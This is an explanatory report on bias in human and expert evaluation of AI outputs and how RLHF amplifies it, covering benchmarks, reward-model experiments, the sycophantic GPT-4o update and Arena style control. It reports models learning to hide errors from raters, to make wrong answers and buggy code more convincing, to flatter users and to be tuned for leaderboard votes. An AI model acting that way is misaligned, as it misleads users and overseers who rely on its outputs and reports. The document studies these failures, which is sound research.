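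The difficult part of detecting disguised copying is finding the source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. When given the original paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected it about 89% of the time. When they first had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 69% and 51% respectively. An expert has the same problem, and may know the literature well without having read or remembered the copied paper.

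Telling reviewers to expect plagiarism can make them see too much of it. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied thought the similarity score should be at least two points lower. The 24% figure takes those corrections into account, although researchers may be quick to see their own work in someone else's. A more serious limitation is that the experts did not check human-written proposals for plagiarism in the same way, so we can't tell whether the AI's ideas were more derivative than people's. The results do show that a blind rating of novelty can miss overlap that a deliberate search will find.

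### Code that passes its tests

Experts can also be harder to satisfy than automated tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its code change, called a patch, satisfies automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

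The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores with the adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

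The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that many of the failures were functional. The maintainers found these faults mostly by reading the code, because the usual automated checks would not run on the old versions of the projects that METR was using. The maintainers knew the software well, had a specific problem to judge each patch against, and were used to dealing with the consequences of the code they accept. METR also paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

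Maintainers may still be biased by style, since nobody tested them with the same patch in two styles. They may have approved some patches with errors that tidy code made harder to notice. When they rejected a working patch for its code quality, style was a legitimate reason, because other programmers would have had to read and change the code later.

Strict reviewers aren't always right, either. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, although they rated the average human patch 90% of the way to acceptance. They seem to have disagreed with past decisions mainly about finishing touches. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may check for one particular solution when others would work. METR checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected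 a valid patch, but it did not choose those problems at random.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would. The models are also at least a year old. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the test had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had entered training data.

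### Expert votes on professional work

Most professional work has no automated tests, so OpenAI used a more careful version of Arena's method to measure it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, at least one by a human professional. They ranked the work and explained their choices. On average, a grader's first comparison for a task took 109 minutes, while doing the task took a professional almost seven hours.

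Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. It was especially strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was the model graders praised most for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, but it scored lower overall. It lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow instructions.

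Many of the formatting problems were plain errors that no client would accept. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, mostly about checking its layout, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. In a close contest, that equals about 35 points on a leaderboard like Arena's. Presentation may not explain all of the gain, because the prompt also told the model to check that its work was complete. As with METR's study, we can't tell whether good formatting made graders miss substantive errors, because nobody gave them the same content in two formats.

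The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. By this measure, graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. Even 71% may make the graders look more consistent than they were, because GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two graders who picked its work at random that often would agree 78% of the time. The researchers found higher agreement on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

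A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Other experts re-examined the cases that GPT-5 had lost and most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and around 3% were for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better. The check covered only losses, so it would not have caught cases that GPT-5 won because the grader missed a serious mistake.

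The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader could therefore guess which work came from an AI, and experiments with authors' names suggest that this guess can change the rating.

Scores have risen quickly, with GPT-5.2 reaching 70.9% by December 2025, again counting ties with the professionals (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running GDPval tasks on new models such as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. However, it reports ratings (Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 1,890) instead of the share of comparisons won against professionals, so its results don't extend the earlier series.

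A model that beats a professional in a comparison may still not do work that an employer would accept. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on its own work and held them to the standards it expects of its staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against detailed marking criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

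Eleven tasks from one organisation are too few to overturn GDPval's results, and the two tests differ in many ways. But the results are compatible, because a grader choosing between two reports can prefer the model's even if both have faults, while an employer has to decide whether the report is good enough to publish.

### Expert-level prompts on Arena

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* allows a rough comparison between experts and the site's ordinary visitors. It lists the scores of 139 models, as of December 2025, on general prompts and on the hardest prompts from expert users. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465, but on expert prompts Claude scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. With that 105-point lead, Claude should beat Grok about 65% of the time on expert prompts, compared with about half the time on general ones.

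These scores are already adjusted for length and formatting, so those features are unlikely to explain the difference. Experts may be better at telling a correct answer from a plausible one. But the prompts were also different, and harder questions could create a gap between two models even if the same visitors voted on both sets. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. This is consistent with experts rewarding correct answers to hard problems, although Claude Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the experts chose correctly.

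### When expertise helps most

Experts need enough time to read an output closely, but extra time doesn't make up for a lack of evidence about how the output performs. In Si and colleagues' second study, reviewers spent an average of 53 minutes on each paper, about half as long as GDPval's graders spent on a first comparison. Yet because they could see the experimental results, they gave lower scores to ideas that a similar panel had rated highly.

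Gathering that evidence took more than 100 hours of work per idea. Similar evidence takes much less work to gather for software and computer-checked proofs, where a machine can do part of the checking. In other fields, it may arrive too late to help a reviewer. A business plan can look sound to an experienced executive and fail two years later for a reason that nobody could have found in the document.

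When reviewers can't wait for results, it helps to give them a specific fault to look for. Gupta and Pruthi's experts knew they were looking for copied methods, and METR's maintainers had to decide whether a patch fixed a particular problem in software they knew well. Experts asked to rate novelty or overall quality have much less direction, so the document's appearance can influence them more. Reviewers looking for a fault will also raise some false alarms, and measuring how many requires including human work of known quality, as METR did.

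## What happens when models are trained on these ratings?

Training on raters' choices can make a model better at winning approval without making it better at its task. Even if a bias changes only a few choices in a hundred, the style it favours can end up in nearly every answer, because the reward model applies the bias every time it scores an answer and training moves the language model towards answers that score well.

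### How a small bias grows

A reward model is trained on which answers raters chose, not on why they chose them, so it can use any feature that helps predict their choices. If raters chose polished answers slightly more often, polish is one such feature. It is also easier to detect than correctness, because lists and headings are visible on the page and an error may not be.

The reward model can learn to favour length even if raters care only about substance. When better answers tend to be longer, length alone predicts many of the raters' choices. Training may then produce longer answers that are no better, and the reward model will still score them highly.

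A simple formula shows what happens next:

R = substance + k × style

R is the reward and k is the weight on style. Suppose k is 0.3, so one unit of substance adds more to the reward than three units of style. Suppose also that a unit of substance takes five units of training effort, a unit of style takes one, and an answer can gain at most five units of style. The developer has ten units of effort available.

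Each unit of effort raises the reward by 0.2 if it goes into substance and by 0.3 if it goes into style. Training therefore improves style until it can't be improved further, and only then improves substance.

| Weight on style | Gain in substance | Gain in style | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

When raters are biased toward style, the reward rises more than it would without the bias, but the model improves only half as much. Anyone who took the reward as a measure of substance would think the improvement was two and a half times its real size. Training can also make answers worse, because a change that adds one unit of style and removes 0.2 units of substance still raises the reward by 0.1.

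In this example, training improves style first whenever k is greater than 0.2, the ratio of the training needed to improve style to the training needed to improve correctness. A weaker bias would do no harm. The numbers are invented, but the real difference is probably large, because a model that can already write lists only has to write them more often, while training has few correct attempts to reinforce on a problem the model can rarely solve.

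How far a habit spreads also depends on β, the strength of the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting model. Suppose raters choose an answer with bullet points over an equally good one without them 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model uses bullet points in 30% of its answers, the share rises to 76% when β is 0.1 and to 96% when β is 0.05.

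Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour. Under light optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Under heavy optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few answers with extremely high rewards may decide the outcome. In their experiments, reward models gave agreement higher rewards than correction on many prompts, and this difference predicted the direction in which the language models' behaviour would change.

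### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs of answers, from which they had removed every example of the format they were studying. Then they added a few pairs that were identical except that one answer had bold text or a list, and always marked the formatted answer as better. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

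| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Even the largest of these additions was only about 500 pairs, but they had an unusually strong effect because they all favoured the format and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. A few careless raters in a normal dataset would have less effect. But real preferences for format may affect far more than 1% of the data. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. People also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, though those answers may have been better in other ways too.

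When the researchers trained language models against these reward models, the formats became more common, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. The effect was strongest with online training, in which the language model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Each new batch of answers may contain something else that the reward model overrates.

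Deleting all the formatted answers was a poor remedy, because it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had more success with a reward model that scores quality and format separately, so that developers can train on the quality score alone. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. But the method needs a count of the feature to be removed, and overconfident claims are harder to count than bold words.

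### Rewarding a model for sounding human

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a companion chatbot directly for sounding human. They built the chatbot from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained a reward model to tell whether a person or a machine had written a reply. The reward model classified 91% of new examples correctly, but its input was only the reply, not the conversation before it. When the researchers trained the chatbot with this reward model, its wording became natural but its replies lacked logical consistency.

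A second version of the reward model also took the conversation as input. It was right 89% of the time, but scored only 31% on a set of deliberately difficult examples, compared with 91% for the first version. It was still the better one to train with, because its scores reflected whether a reply made sense in context.

Much the same happened with the reward for empathy. A reward model that gave each reply a single score picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for one that reasoned in words before choosing. But training the chatbot against the single score made its replies longer and longer, until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the data were typically longer, and longer replies often were better, but the reward model had learned to score replies mainly by length. Its high accuracy on existing replies did not prevent the chatbot from raising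 its score by writing longer ones.

The experiment shows that training a model to sound human can make its replies less sensible, but the paper does not count how often the natural-sounding replies were illogical. The human-likeness reward came from labels of who wrote each reply, not from ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that raters would have rewarded the same replies.

An AI judge preferred the finished chatbot to the original Qwen model 80% of the time, although the chatbot scored lower on a test of memory, consistency and common sense in conversation (35%, down from 45%). This is a less clear example because the drop came from the earlier instruction tuning, which lowered the score to 29%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 35%.

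### When raters see only part of the work

A rater can read all of a chatbot's answer, but may see only a log or summary of what an AI agent did on a computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed what RLHF does in that case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their theory, the rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then selects the behaviour that appears most valuable to the rater, which may not be the behaviour that is actually most valuable.

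Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both compared with the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's behaviour looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it by more on average. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value to reduce the average amount by which the rater underestimates its behaviour. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and RLHF selects a worse behaviour over the best one, that behaviour must show at least one of these faults.

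Either can occur in one of their examples. An agent has installed a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can stop there or try to install a second program, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also suppress the error messages, which loses 1 more point if the installation fails. The rater sees only the log, so if the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

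Suppose first that the installation works half the time, and that a rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks the two explanations equally likely. Now suppose instead that it works 10% of the time, and that the rater is 90% sure of a hidden failure. The average values are as follows:

| Agent's behaviour | Trusting rater: true value | Trusting rater: apparent value | Suspicious rater: true value | Suspicious rater: apparent value |
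|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The more trusting rater thinks the agent does best when it hides errors, although logging them is worth more. This is called deceptive inflation. When the rater is suspicious, the agent ought to stop, but stopping looks to the rater like a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the log will at least prove that the agent hid nothing. This is called overjustification, and it means that making raters more suspicious does not necessarily solve the problem.

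The researchers confirmed these predictions in small simulations that used formulas in place of human raters. When they gave the learning system an accurate description of what the rater believed, it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but nobody has such a description of real people. The theory also assumes that raters respond sensibly to whatever they can see, so it leaves out style bias itself. But an unchecked claim in a polished answer resembles a hidden error in a log, because the rater sees the sentence and has to guess whether it is true.

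### More approval, but no more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people by having evaluators judge the work of small models before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

In the first task, Llama 2 7B chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and one on people's judgements of arguments in the same kind of task.

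In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. The benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether a program was correct. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, typically writing only two or three simple tests.

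| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers became more convincing. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

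On the questions, the trained model persuaded evaluators partly through its competent style. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the new program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the old one, but it passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Training had led the model to write code whose errors the evaluators' checks missed, and those errors would have been easier to spot in cleaner code.

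Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. This time correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training didn't reward better arguments, so evaluators were often unsure about them.

### Was the experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticise this set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training on the questions, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer and could only guess and argue well. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could judge only the argument. When the critics ran the code themselves, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

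They then repeated the experiment with Arena votes as the reward, but used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the passage but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The missing passage was therefore important but may not have been the whole cause.

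The original experimenters replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check it. Some raters do lack that time, but this does not explain why the model answering the questions could not read the passage either.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so they did not test whether wrong answers became more convincing. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is still good evidence that RLHF *can* make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward is assigned without access to the facts, but its figures are not a reliable estimate of how much this happens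 in ordinary training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

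The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment that separated the changes, so it is unknown how much the button-based reward contributed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

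Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy goes beyond style bias, because a model that agrees with a false belief changes what it asserts as well as how it sounds. The feedback also came from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages, not from raters paid to compare answers. But the training process was as described above, with a reward that was easy to raise by pleasing people. Training made the model more sycophantic even though OpenAI's written rules for its models have a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out (quoted in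 Fortune, 2025).

### Rewards that a program can check

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, offer users an optional trial phase, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, so they would do more to catch a bias after training than to prevent it.

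A more direct change is to use rewards that don't depend on anyone's impression. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which is the newest of the three methods in Lambert's account of post-training. In late 2025, the Echo-N1 team described the field as having spent a year perfecting this method for mathematics and code. A program that fails its tests gets no reward for tidy comments, so style has close to zero weight in that part of training. Shapira and colleagues add that if a reward of this kind still favours bad answers, the checker is at fault. Developers can correct a checker more easily than the taste of thousands of raters.

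The checker has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues also used a verifiable reward for programs in their experiment, but it consisted of two easy tests, and the model learned to pass those.

Even a perfect checker can leave out qualities that developers want. When the same researchers rewarded correct answers to questions, the arguments for those answers stayed unconvincing. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed a project's tests, some because the code was poor. A developer who wants clear explanations and readable code still has to reward those qualities, usually by relying on someone's judgement of how the output reads.

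Many requests, such as those for advice, essays, business plans and comfort, have no checker. The same model must handle both these and mathematics, so developers combine several rewards. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and that the relative weights shape how the model behaves. It says a shift in those weights probably helped produce the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

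## How much does style move public leaderboards?

Training a model to please raters also helps it on public leaderboards, where visitors tend to vote for longer answers. On Arena in 2024, one model dropped twelve places when the analysis controlled for length and formatting. Headings, lists and bold text had much less effect than length.

These features measure presentation, so the leaderboards are evidence about one part of competent style. They provide almost no evidence about typicality, or about whether voters favour text that sounds human.

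### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that produces Arena's scores:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference between their answers, either in length in tokens or in the number of lists, headings or bold phrases. Each γ is the weight of that difference in people's votes. The calculation estimates the strengths and weights together. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the calculation attributes that tendency to γ₁, the weight for length, instead of to the models. The new strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

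For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

An answer of 520 tokens scores 0.02 against one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens scores 0.33 against one of 20. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would hardly notice the first and could not miss the second. LMSYS then normalises each feature so that the weights are comparable. It fitted the model three times, with these results:

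| Features in the calculation | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS does not define the unit of the normalised features. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a fairly typical difference between two answers. If LMSYS did this, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would gain 0.249 in log-odds, or about 43 points on the leaderboard scale, and would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The same difference would add 5 points for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold text.

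The number of extra words an answer needs to gain the 43 points depends on the standard deviation, which LMSYS does not report. If the standard deviation were one third, the answer would have to be twice as long as its rival.

Lists have a weight of 0.111 when the calculation leaves out length, but only 0.031 when it includes length. The difference arises because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so someone who looked only at formatting would overestimate the preference for lists.

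The weight on length has changed little since. When LMArena repeated the analysis in April 2025 with extra features, the weight was 0.238, or about 41 points. Arena (2025) also found the style weights fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. Many people had used chatbots for more than two years by then, but there was no sign that they had learned to discount long answers.

### The rankings before and after

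These are some of the changes in rank from 2024, for all prompts and for a harder subset:

| Model | All prompts, ordinary | All prompts, style control | Hard prompts, ordinary | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
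| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Models could share a rank if the votes did not clearly separate them. Five models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash (not shown in the table), tied for sixth on the ordinary leaderboard. With style control, their ranks ranged from 4th to 18th.

The two models that fell furthest, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, were small, cheap versions of larger models. GPT-4o-mini had ranked above one of the full-sized versions of GPT-4o, and style control reversed their order. We would expect this if good presentation had been hiding a gap in ability, but it isn't independent confirmation. LMSYS began its work on style partly because users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, so a method that lowered GPT-4o-mini and raised Claude was likely to look convincing.

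A small weight can still greatly change the rank of a model with an unusual style. Claude 3 Opus rose only from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. The model presumably used less formatting than its rivals.

### Cheerful answers and emojis

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added each response's emoji count and tone to the calculation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic and highly encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

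Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 98 points. They beat negative ones 78% of the time and merely positive ones 55%. Arena takes this as a sign that people prefer emotional expression to dry, factual replies.

However, those win rates don't account for length, formatting or which models wrote the answers. LMArena did this analysis because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. If the newer models are also more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about cheerfulness. When LMArena controlled for each model's strength and the other style features, the weights for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. LMArena doesn't explain how it scaled the tone labels, so we can't reliably convert these weights into points. Still, the 64% figure almost certainly exaggerates the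 effect of tone.

Tone can also be hard to separate from content. In LMArena's example of a negative answer, the chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the correct number is one. A voter could reject this answer for its tone or for the mistake. Very negative answers did better than expected, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena thinks this is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

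Emojis had a weight of −0.004, so there is no evidence that they won votes by themselves. They may still help indirectly, because an answer full of emojis is more likely to be labelled "very positive".

These results are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people slightly prefer a less human-like tone. Their measure mostly captures intimacy, such as the use of "I", while LMArena's captures enthusiasm, and a reply can be enthusiastic about the user's question without being intimate.

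### What Arena corrects for now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style had different effects there. It announced no such exception for text, where the style-controlled ranking appears to be the default. The difference for search suggests that a style weight estimated from one kind of task may be wrong for another.

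LMArena also planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but its released leaderboard history includes only versions with and without ordinary style control.

In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases that have little to do with style to its formula, which already had a term for length. Arena had begun to turn some ordinary one-to-one chats into blind comparisons, and found that voters in these favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

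### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on the weekend of 5 April 2025 and promoted its Arena score of 1,417. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere, and Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 7 April that this version fell from second place to fifth with style control on.

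LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". It also promised to test the released version, which was in 32nd place by 12 April.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

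The case is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. It also suggests that style control removes only part of the gain. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, the tuned version should have fallen close to the released one under style control, but it fell only three places. Some of the remaining gain may be due to style that the four features don't measure, such as enthusiasm, and the tuned version did drop further when LMArena controlled for sentiment. The tuning may also have made the answers more useful.

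The size of the gap is unclear, because The Decoder does not mention whether the 32nd place was with or without style control. It also points out that many models had nearly the same score, so 27 places would be a smaller difference in votes than it sounds.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a company that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes the score.

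### Testing many versions in private

The rules still let companies test several unreleased versions anonymously before choosing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, a figure Willison quotes. Their main objection is that every score contains some luck, so the best of many will usually be too high.

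Arena replied that the effect is small. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also argued that any substantial rise in score has to come from a real improvement in the model.

The first part of that reply addresses luck but not style. A version that wins because it writes longer answers will keep winning with new voters, since they like longer answers too. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A company that tests 27 versions and keeps the most popular is selecting for what Arena's voters prefer, which may be better answers or better presentation.

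Singh and colleagues also showed that training a model on Arena's conversations greatly improved its results on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts where an AI judge scores the answers. Arena objected, fairly, that this was not evidence about human votes, although Arena-Hard results are highly correlated with results from human votes on Arena.

### Another leaderboard, with the same preference for length

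Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, opened a rival leaderboard in September 2025. On this leaderboard, *SEAL Showdown* (2025), people chat with a model of their choice and sometimes see a second, anonymous answer beside that model's. They pick the better answer, or rate both good or both bad, and then continue the conversation. Each person has one verified account. Most requests are everyday questions and small talk, and only 12% involve code.

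There was a clear preference for longer answers. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter; the rest were losses and ties. These figures are unadjusted, so they may partly reflect a real advantage of models that write longer answers.

Scale controls for three features, namely length, the amount of formatting and how long each answer took to load. The table shows each model's rank with no controls, with one at a time and with all three:

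| Model | None | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Without style controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first. The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 rose four places when Scale controlled for formatting, because it often replied in plain text. Scale had not asked it to format its replies, and adding that instruction to the prompt might have won it some votes without making it any more capable.

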